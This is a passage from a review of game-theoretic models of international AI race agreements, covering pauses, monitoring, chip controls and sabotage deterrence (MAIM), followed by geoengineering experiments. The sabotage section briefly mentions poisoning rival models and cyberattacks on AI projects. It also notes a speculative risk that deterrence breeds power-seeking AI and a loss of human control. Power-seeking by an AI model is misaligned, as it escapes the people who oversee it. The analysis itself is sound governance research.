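If nobody races, development is slow and safe, every party has an equal chance of winning, and each gets 1 − W + W/5.

| Parties racing | W = 0.1: restrain | W = 0.1: race | W = 0.3: restrain | W = 0.3: race | W = 1: restrain | W = 1: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.920 | – | 0.760 | – | 0.200 | – |
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.960 | 0.672 | 0.960 | 0 | 0.960 |
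| 2 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.644 | 0.782 | 0 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.821 | 0.616 | 0.704 | 0 | 0.293 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.777 | 0.588 | 0.651 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 5 | – | 0.736 | – | 0.608 | – | 0.160 |

A party that leaves the agreement moves from the "restrain" column to the "race" column one row down. When W is 0.1, three parties restrain and two race in the stable outcome. Each racer gets 0.874, which is more than the 0.828 each member gets, but a member that left would get only 0.821 and a racer that joined would get only 0.864.

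However, the agreement achieves even less than the pollution treaty, in which three countries made larger cuts than they would have made alone. Here, once two parties are racing, each of the other three does best by holding back whether or not it has signed, so an agreement can at most determine which three hold back.

When W is 0.3, all five race, although each would get 0.76 under universal restraint and gets only 0.608 in the race. The same happens when W is 1. The rule behind these results is simple. Once somebody is racing, another party gains by becoming the mth racer if

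W/m > 0.04,

because it gets a one-in-m chance of the winner's advantage in exchange for 4 more points of risk. Universal restraint is stable only while W is 0.05 or less, and above 0.2 nobody restrains. So the coalition disappears at a point where four-fifths of the prize still goes to everyone.

The figure of 4 points is arbitrary, and a higher risk per racer would raise these limits. But the risk has to be very high when the winner takes all. With five parties, each gets 0.2 under universal restraint, so a party will refrain from racing alone only if doing so carries at least an 80 percent risk of disaster. With two parties, each gets 0.5 and the required risk is 50 percent. With n parties, the required risk is 1 − 1/n, because each additional party reduces everyone's share under restraint but doesn't change the reward for racing alone.

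These percentages are so high partly because a disaster in the example is no worse than losing. Suppose instead that a disaster also harms each party by C, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, and that a lone racer runs that model's 15 percent risk of disaster. Universal restraint then holds without enforcement if C is at least 4.33 with five parties, or 2.33 with two. Parties that consider a disaster ten times as bad as losing the prize would hold back with either number of parties.

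### Threatening a general race

The agreement can also rely on a threat. Suppose that if the others catch a party racing, they all start racing too, early enough to have an equal chance of winning. When W is 1, a cheat gets 0.96 if nobody notices and 0.16 if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, the threat deters cheating as long as

0.96(1 − p) + 0.16p ≤ 0.20,

which requires p to be at least 95 percent. With two parties it has to be at least 92 percent, so the number of parties matters surprisingly little here. A five-party agreement starts from a smaller share of the prize, but the general race that punishes a cheat is also worse for it.

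The winner's advantage, W, matters much more. With five parties, reducing W from 1 to 0.3 lowers the required chance of detection from 95 to 57 percent. The threat to race remains credible at 0.3, since every party does best by racing once another has started.

At 0.1 it is no longer credible. After one party starts to race, only one other wants to follow, and the remaining three hold back. The cheat then gets 0.874 if caught, which is less than the 0.92 it had under the agreement, so a 47 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Negotiators who can't improve inspections may therefore do better to focus on how the parties share the results.

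### Reducing the number of parties

Another approach is to include only the parties that matter most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition of states. They would be the first members of an executive council that other states with power or leverage over AI development could join later. The stated reason for keeping the council small is to make the agreement more responsive and flexible.

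In the five-party example, reducing the number of potential racers from five to two lowers the risk needed for unaided restraint from 80 to 50 percent. A small council does not achieve this by itself, because the other three parties can still race. The draft depends on the two leaders being able to stop anyone else from advancing towards superintelligence, and on both being willing to pressure their own friends.

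Models of AI agreements often assume only two parties, so this problem does not arise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes a race between two major states or blocs, and compares agreements by how much the first to defect would improve its chance of winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also has two players, with a payoff of 3 for racing alone and 5 each for mutual restraint. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams, but the teams cannot form an agreement. None of these models shows how many parties would sign, so there is little AI-specific work to check the five-party example against.

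Treating a bloc as one player also assumes that its members stay together. If each member could race alone, they would need a stable agreement among themselves.

### Paying with knowledge

A leader might also persuade the others to stay out of the race by offering them knowledge in return, as Stafford and Trager (2022) propose in their preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons.

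In the model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs 1 and sometimes yields a discovery, which brings benefits at once. Any discovery may also complete transformative AI, the model's term for a breakthrough that ends the race. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states.

Under the pact, the lagging state stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the lagging state one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself. If the lagging state does any research, or the leader fails to share, both permanently return to racing.

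The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and the laggard receives only technology the leader has already tested.

Whether both parties will accept depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's cases, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of completing transformative AI. A leader working alone would therefore need 25 periods on average.

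| Laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts | refuses | race |
| 2 | accepts | accepts | pact |
| 3 or more | refuses | accepts | race |

A pact is feasible only when the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking to agree to stop, while a leader three ahead is so likely to win that it sees no reason to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. When they are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without a pact.

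High stakes can make the pact possible. In the case above, a state that loses the race loses 4 in every later period. When Stafford and Trager lower this loss to 1, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share, whatever the gap. In the five-party example, a larger winner's advantage made cooperation harder because restraint required every party to give up its chance of a certain win. The pact gives the leader that win and requires it only to share what it knows along the way.

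The laggard has to accept that it will lose. In the model, it accepts this because it would probably lose anyway, but a government that expects defeat to end its independence might prefer even a small chance of winning. The model also ends when transformative AI arrives, so the laggard cannot bargain for a share of the prize itself.

If the leader pays the laggard money not to race, the deal can unravel. The leader keeps researching while the laggard does not, so the gap between them grows, and once the laggard is too far behind to race, the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this starts racing before then, and a leader that foresees that response stops paying even earlier, until no deal is possible. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to race to remain real. In some cases, though, only money works. Money works better when discoveries are rare,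 because it then takes the leader a long time to get far enough ahead to stop paying.

The pact can hold even when monitoring is poor. In one extension, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research unless an accident reveals it. The laggard still complies if transformative AI is far off or if accidents are likely or severe. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. This also works for some parameter values, although a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating. Stafford and Trager do not test what happens when neither side can observe the other.

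With several laggards, a single set of terms might not suit everyone. Given the numbers in the table, a leader could make a deal with a state two discoveries behind but not with one closer or further back. This is only suggestive, because a third racer would change the payoffs for the other two. Stafford and Trager's example of a wider pact is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they treat as a bargain between two groups, the nuclear powers and everyone else, even though it has many members.

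### Punishing only those who promised

Other models use *evolutionary* game theory, in which players copy whoever has been more successful instead of calculating what their rivals will do. Researchers use these models to study which behaviour spreads. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a population of AI developers who race in pairs.

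A safe developer works at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed s. The faster developer wins the prize, and if both are equally fast, they share it. An unsafe developer loses all its benefits with probability p. If the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when s(1 − p) is above 1.

Unsafe behaviour spreads over a wider range, as long as 3s(1 − p) is above 1. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the ranges are:

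| Risk to an unsafe developer | Better for the developers together | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| below 33% | unsafe | unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe |
| above 78% | safe | safe |

Only the middle range of risk needs regulation. In earlier work, Han and colleagues found that punishing all unsafe behaviour helps in that range but can do harm in the low-risk range, where it slows innovation that benefits the developers as a group. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance, and regulators usually don't when a technology is new.

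One proposed solution is to let developers pledge to be safe and to punish only those who break the pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but most of the committed strategies in the model then take risks too, so refusing gives it no advantage over a careful rival. Punishment slows the cheat down. In one case, a developer lowers its own speed from 1 to 0.7 to cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. An outside institution can also impose the penalty.

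Han and colleagues find that such pledges lead to good outcomes in all three ranges of a short race, and that in the middle range they produce more safety than punishment alone. With five parties, a pledge that required everyone's signature would work like the threat of a general race, since one refusal would release all the others. A single party that preferred racing could then prevent the agreement. Han and colleagues' two-player version doesn't show whether a pledge among only some of the five would hold.

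The finding that unsafe work can be better for everyone also depends on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own benefits. Stafford and Trager criticize the evolutionary approach for assuming that a kind of natural selection can weed out unsafe developers, because they think failures also harm everyone else. Developers also need a series of races to see which behaviour succeeded and imitate it. That may reasonably describe companies releasing one product after another, but it fits poorly with a race that is decided once.

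## Race models over time: speed, detection and response

Developers in a real race can change speed at any time, watch each other and respond to what they see. The threat of a general race can therefore sustain an agreement to hold back. The one-shot models left out this threat.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research, which neither firm controls, raises a *safety threshold* at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The *hazard* (λ) is the rate at which disasters arrive during that time. At a hazard of 0.7, the chance of a disaster within one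 unit of time is about 50 percent.

Only the leading firm's capability affects the hazard, so two firms racing side by side are no more dangerous than one racing alone.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns a profit at each moment of

exp(αA − βB),

where α is greater than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. If both race, both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at the rate r.

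To *pace* is to develop at speed g, the rate at which the threshold rises. If two firms both start at the threshold and pace forever, they run no risk and their profits grow at rate g(α − β). Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, and the hazard λ is the same at every level above the threshold. Joint pacing is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times current profit, and joint racing is worth 1/(2 + λ) times current profit.

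| Hazard (λ) | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | racing, and no lasting joint pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | both pacing and racing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | pacing, but not racing |

The results change at two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1.

Both follow from what a firm gives up when it slows from racing to pacing. If its rival slows too, the firm loses 0.5 of profit growth but avoids the hazard, so joint pacing is worthwhile only when the hazard is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, joint pacing cannot last, because whatever its rival does, either firm can get at least the value of joint racing by racing.

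Now suppose the rival races regardless. A firm slightly ahead can still escape the hazard for a while by slowing down, but it loses the full growth of 1 from its own progress, and its rival keeps gaining on it. It prefers to race as long as the hazard is below 1. Above 1, a leader prefers to slow down, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms face a trust dilemma like those in the one-shot models. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces as well, both are safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to keep a leader from slowing if it expects its rival to race.

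### How the firms hold each other to the pace

In this model, firms sustain pacing by following a forgiving strategy. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races until it has caught up, and then both pace again. The leader may pause to let its rival catch up. Because the rival responds at once, a firm that speeds up adds to the danger without gaining a lasting lead.

The firms could instead threaten to race forever after any breach. This threat is credible when the hazard is no higher than the upper cutoff, and it sustains pacing whenever joint pacing is worth more than joint racing. With constant hazard, that again means a hazard above the lower cutoff of 0.5. The forgiving strategy does equally well, so pacing does not depend on permanent punishment. In Lehmann's and Finus and Furini's repeated games, cooperation did depend on permanent punishments, which everyone would want to call off.

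The hazards in the table are much higher than they look. When both firms race, their profits double every 0.69 units of time, so a hazard of 0.5 means a 29 percent chance of disaster during each doubling, and a hazard of 1 means a 50 percent chance. Firms facing hazards below the lower cutoff therefore accept up to a 29 percent chance of losing all their profits for each doubling, partly because a disaster costs them nothing beyond those profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace at lower hazards if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

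Pacing also has to begin early. Capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that are already too far ahead of safety face both the danger and the lost growth while they wait. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms following the pacing strategy will wait for safety only if it needs less than about 0.07 units of time to catch up, a tenth of the time racing takes to double their profits. If safety is further behind, they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

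Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less speed by waiting for it. If g is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But the model assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous crossing it would be. Real firms might agree to pace and still disagree about what speed that means.

### Developing in secret

AI companies usually have internal models that are more advanced than those they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, creates no risk and remains invisible to the rival.

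A firm can now race for L units of time before its rival sees any sign of it. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps, because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it. With the same values of α, β, g and r and a constant hazard, their formula for the value of cheating reduces to

1/(1.5 + λ) − exp(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

With no lag, this is 1/(2 + λ), the value of joint racing. As the lag grows, it rises towards 1/(1.5 + λ), the value of racing against a rival that never responds. Pacing survives as long as cheating is worth no more than 0.40, which gives these limits:

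| Hazard (λ) | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, a lag of 0.20 would be about 3.5 months and a lag of 0.61 about 10.5 months. These figures are only illustrative. The discount rate of 3 would then exceed 200 percent a year, far more than real investors require. More patient firms tolerate longer lags, so lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the limit at a hazard of 0.7 from 0.20 to 0.47.

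The table also shows that monitoring matters most at intermediate levels of danger. When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms would not pace even if they could see everything. When it is 1 or more, a firm gains nothing by cheating, even if nobody ever finds out. In between, a firm can benefit from letting others see its internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators, because its rival then has less reason to suspect it and, if the rival does the same, less chance to exploit it. Openness doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace, however, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

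### Waiting for the other side to stop

The firms discussed so far have to notice when a rival speeds up, but in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, they have to notice when a rival stops. Stopping is irreversible in that model, and only further development creates danger, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

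A delay in detection puts the firm that stops first at a disadvantage. While its rival keeps advancing, it loses business and remains exposed to disaster. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, as it is certain to do eventually. If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they go past the safe point because each would like to stop second. The expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay, provided payoffs far in the future meet a technical condition.

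Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops racing. If firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to find out before stopping. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. Once detection becomes faster still, stopping first puts a firm at so little disadvantage that the equilibrium in which both stop returns. An agreement could avoid some of this problem by fixing a date on which both sides stop, so that neither has to go first. Monitoring would then only have to reveal breaches, which it does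 well in the model with a safety threshold.

### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, an AI leader and a follower six months behind. The follower makes 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because it would have less and less left to learn.

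If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps adding computer chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that breaks out later in the pause has more computing power and catches up sooner. It would need 8.6 months to catch up after one year of pause and 5.7 months after two. This catch-up time is the leader's response window, and it shrinks even while both countries comply with the pause.

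At each review of the agreement, the countries play a prisoner's dilemma. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader breaks out | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan calculates these payoffs by assigning a value of 1 to survival and 4 to strategic control. The countries share the value of control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing to the end reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

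If a country breaks out and the other notices in time, the other resumes development and both get 1.0. If q is the chance of detection within the response window, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so deterrence requires

q ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

This is far less than the 95 percent in the earlier five-party winner-takes-all example, where a general race was worth almost as much as the agreement. Here the race is worth 1.5 less than cooperation.

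That difference of 1.5 is also the most either country will pay for monitoring. Gan defines m as the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose an ongoing breakout, and assumes that monitoring costs each country 27m, so neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The chance of detection within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383. With m at its maximum, the window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

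| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring would still deter a breakout, but its burden would outweigh the agreement's benefits, so both countries would prefer the race, which gives them a payoff of 1.0.

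If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.4 months, and the agreement lasts at least until month 31.8. Gan's game no longer applies at that point, because he assumes a 36-month pause and a follower that broke out would not catch up before the leader was due to restart. The month 31.8 limit therefore does not mean that deterrence has failed.

### What changes the date

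The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on the inputs. These are Gan's results when he changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it cannot start |
| Responding takes one month after detection | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of the control in a race | 10.8 |
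| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | it cannot start |

A month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months, so negotiators have good reason to settle in advance what each side may do after a breach. The response window shrinks only because computing power grows. A pause that also capped the number of chips would prevent this, although the parties would have to verify the cap as well.

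Requiring both countries to do the same safety research makes cooperation less dangerous, which raises the value of complying and the amount each side will pay for monitoring. The requirement does not slow the follower's catch-up, but a shorter window is now enough.

In this model, the countries' similarity makes the agreement harder to sustain. If they are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and the response window depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months, but it can't start at the baseline monitoring cost if a decisive lead is six months.

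Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. He derives the follower's catch-up time but fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months. If the breakout time also shrinks, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have signed and paid for the monitoring, so the agreement still depends on each expecting the other to comply.

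The example also assumes that the follower would gain from breaking out. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader has far more computing power when it restarts, and it is still first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to gain a military advantage. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little to gain by cheating, and the clock in the example matters much less.

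At the level of monitoring required to deter a breakout, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, while the agreement is worth only 1.5. The agreement therefore protects poorly against a government that values winning more than Gan assumes.

### Would the other side resume the race?

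In Gan's game, a country that detects a breakout gets 1.0 by resuming the race and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it resumes. But racing is more dangerous when both countries do it. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 53 percent instead of 40, with everything else the same, the country would keep waiting, and the risk of detection would not deter a rival that knew this.

This is more than a theoretical possibility, because the scenario behind Gan's game is much more dangerous than the game's payoffs reflect. In the simulation, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for a completed 36-month pause. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, the leader initially prefers waiting to racing after a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier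 to survive, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

In a much safer scenario, where uncontrolled development by the leader carries a 25 percent risk, the threat to resume is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline monitoring cost. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 5.3. The headline date of 18.9 months therefore applies to an intermediate level of danger, where governments fear a race enough to make an agreement but not enough to refuse to race.

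Greater danger helps prevent a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a lone racer creates as much danger as two, so a race that is too dangerous to join is also too dangerous to start. In Gan's game, a lone racer runs half the risk of two, and it can count on the victim's caution to keep the risk low. The effect of greater danger therefore depends a good deal on how much danger a second racer adds. It adds little if the main danger comes from the most advanced system in the world, but more if each project could cause its own disaster or if a close race makes the rivals hurry.

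### Sabotage

The injured party could also attack the project that broke the agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call a standoff based on this threat *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state refrains from a destabilizing AI project because it expects its rivals to disable the project. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), attacks could escalate from cyberattacks and poisoning models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

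Sabotage has some advantages over a threat to race. It can still work when it is too late to catch up, provided the cheat hasn't yet gained a decisive advantage. A state that is too far behind to race can also use it. And it could reduce the danger of a breakout, since it stops one dangerous project instead of starting another.

Sabotage could also punish a cheat more severely. Gan does not model sabotage, but suppose a cheat caught in his game got 0 instead of 1.0, and the attack took no longer than resuming the race. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would then fall from 32 to 22 percent, and the shortest workable response window from 6.9 to 4.4 months. The agreement could last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9.

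These figures assume that the other state would carry out the attack. It would do so only if it expected more from attacking than the 0.6 it gets by waiting, and the target might retaliate with conventional or nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that bombing is unnecessary. They also want each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge, because a state could otherwise mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider attack.

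In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on whether each side can see and disrupt the other's work well enough. States could deliberately increase both abilities, and Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest espionage, verification and jointly controlled off-switches. Deterrence would then differ little from an agreement, since a state that opens its data centres to inspection and shares control of the off-switch with a rival has accepted most of what a restraint agreement would require.

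*Against racing to AGI* objects that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who is unaware of it. It also warns that attacks could escalate to nuclear war, although it concedes that an uncontrolled race raises this risk too. It argues that deterrence would probably be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. This resembles Gan's clock and may be a harder problem for sabotage, because a project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide from attackers as well as inspectors.

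A less obvious objection is that states in a standoff would want AI systems that strongly favour their owner and police its rivals. If developing such systems encourages power-seeking behaviour, years of successful deterrence could make humans more likely to eventually lose control of AI. This objection is speculative, and it applies less to a cooperative pause in which both sides share safety research.

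Deterrence by sabotage also requires that only states that respond to threats can build dangerous AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors would therefore keep large numbers of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremist groups. Neither a threat to race nor a threat to attack solves this problem of third parties by itself.

### The smallest head start

However the parties enforce an agreement, a cheat gains less if it can get only a small head start. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on AI chips with built-in controls, use this to compare kinds of agreement. They give each state a payoff of 1 under the agreement, U if it wins a race, and 0 if it loses or if there is a catastrophe. If P is the chance of catastrophe in a race and H is the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win, the agreement is stable when

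U × (1 − P) × H < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (U = 1.5) and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent (P), a party does better by keeping the agreement as long as its chance of winning after defecting (H) is below 74 percent. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, that limit falls to 56 percent. Raising the chance of catastrophe to one third would then bring the limit up to 75 percent.

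Controls built into the chips could either report what computations the chips have performed, so that others can verify compliance, or block forbidden computations altogether. Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting may be more stable, although blocking seems to offer the stronger agreement. With reporting, each state can abandon its restraint as soon as it sees that the other has done so, which leaves the first defector with little more than a 50 percent chance of winning.

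If the chips enforce the rules themselves, a state might secretly find a way around the controls and apply it to many chips at once. Its rivals would need time to unlock their own chips, so a control that nobody can switch off quickly could give that state a very large head start. This possibility alone might keep states from signing an agreement.

This argument depends on fast detection. If a state could take a decisive step within hours of breaking the rules, its rivals' freedom to respond would not help them, and chips that block violations would be safer. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a fast step plausible. Their calculation also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. They concede that states would probably prefer defeat, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive than the calculation suggests.

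If an agreement is easy to abandon, its collapse could also start a much faster race than the one it had stopped, because both sides accumulate chips during the pause that they could immediately turn to forbidden work. A deliberate cheater would gain only a small head start, which discourages cheating, but a false alarm or a minor breach could still bring the agreement down. Chips that enforce the rules would slow such a collapse. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between deterring a deliberate breakout and making an accidental collapse less dangerous.

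## Experiments and role-play exercises

The models assume that parties work out their best choices correctly and expect everyone else to do the same. Economists can test this by having people play similar games for real money. Most of the relevant experiments are about solar geoengineering, where the models make fairly exact predictions.

### Free-driving and countering

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested Weitzman's free-driver prediction with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two and had to agree on each decision. Their instructions never mentioned the climate and called cooling "production". After ten rounds in pairs, the teams played fifteen rounds in groups of six. Two teams in each group wanted 2 units of cooling, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10.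 A team that produced g units, between 0 and 15, earned

150 − 4g − 10 × |G − G*|,

where G is the group's total cooling, G* is the amount the team wanted, and the bars mean that too much and too little count alike. A unit of cooling cost 4 to produce and was worth 10 to a team that wanted more, so such a team always gained by producing it. A total of 6 was best for the group, but theory predicted that the teams wanting 10 would produce 10.

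In half the sessions, each team could also cancel up to 15 units of cooling, at the same cost. Theory predicted that the teams wanting 10 would then produce as much as they could, the teams wanting 2 would cancel as much as they could, and the teams in the middle would bring the total to 6. That is the ideal total, but the group would waste a lot of money reaching it.

The table compares average earnings per round with the predictions, which assume that teams wanting the same amount share the work equally. The best possible total was 716.

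| Cooling the team wanted | No countering: predicted | No countering: actual | Countering: predicted | Countering: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 33 |
| 6 | 110 | 109 | 138 | 67 |
| 10 | 130 | 115 | 50 | 23 |
| All six teams together | 620 | 588 | 476 | 246 |

Without countering, the free-driver prediction did very well. Average cooling was 9.8, and the teams that wanted 10 produced 86 percent of it.

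With countering, average cooling was 5.97, almost exactly the predicted 6, but the groups hit 6 in only 4.4 percent of rounds. Total cooling was zero or less in about 23 percent of rounds and 15 or more in about 16 percent. The groups lost 22 percent of the best possible total to wasted effort, less than the predicted third. They lost another 44 percent by missing the target, where theory had predicted no loss.

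Abatayo and colleagues suggest that the teams at the two extremes held back to avoid an escalation. If so, their restraint made things worse by making them harder for the other teams to predict. Countering also meant that every team had to adjust to other teams' mistakes, not only the teams that wanted 10. Pairs of teams lost only 8 percent by missing the target, much less than groups of six. The losses in the larger groups shrank with practice but never disappeared, and governments would not have fifteen rounds to practice with the real climate.

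The experiment suggests that a clash could be considerably worse than the theory predicts, at least with many parties. If governments foresaw this, they would have more reason to sign a treaty than they have in Heyen and colleagues' model. But the players could not sign treaties, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done so. The sample was small, with six groups of six teams in each version. The game also left out side effects of cooling and responses such as military action, which might restrain a free-driver.

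### Paying the free-driver

The teams that wanted less cooling could easily have paid the free-drivers to stop at 6 units. Each of the two free-driving teams would have lost 32 by stopping there, or 64 together, while each of the other four teams would have gained 40, or 160 together. But no team would pay 64 alone to gain 40, so at least two had to contribute, and each would have preferred that others pay.

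Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, allowed such payments in an experiment with 264 students. The 72 students who played without payments were the same ones as in the experiment above, so their results do not independently confirm free-driving. Another 72 could make free-form offers, in which one team promised another any sum up to 150 for a chosen level of production. The remaining 120 used a more structured procedure, in which a team that wanted less cooling could offer 34 or 70 for a total of 2 or 6 units, and the two free-driving teams shared the money only if both complied. All offers were binding.

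| Groups of six teams | No payments | Free-form offers | Structured offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooling (6 is best) | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Share of the best possible total earnings | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Rounds with at least one payment | – | 68% | 28% |

Free-form offers made no statistically detectable difference. Structured offers removed about 40 percent of the excess cooling, even with less frequent payments, because each offer automatically went to both free-driving teams. Teams making free-form offers often failed to coordinate. When they made at least two offers to free-driving teams in the same round, all the offers went to the same free-driving team 36 percent of the time, and the other could carry on as before.

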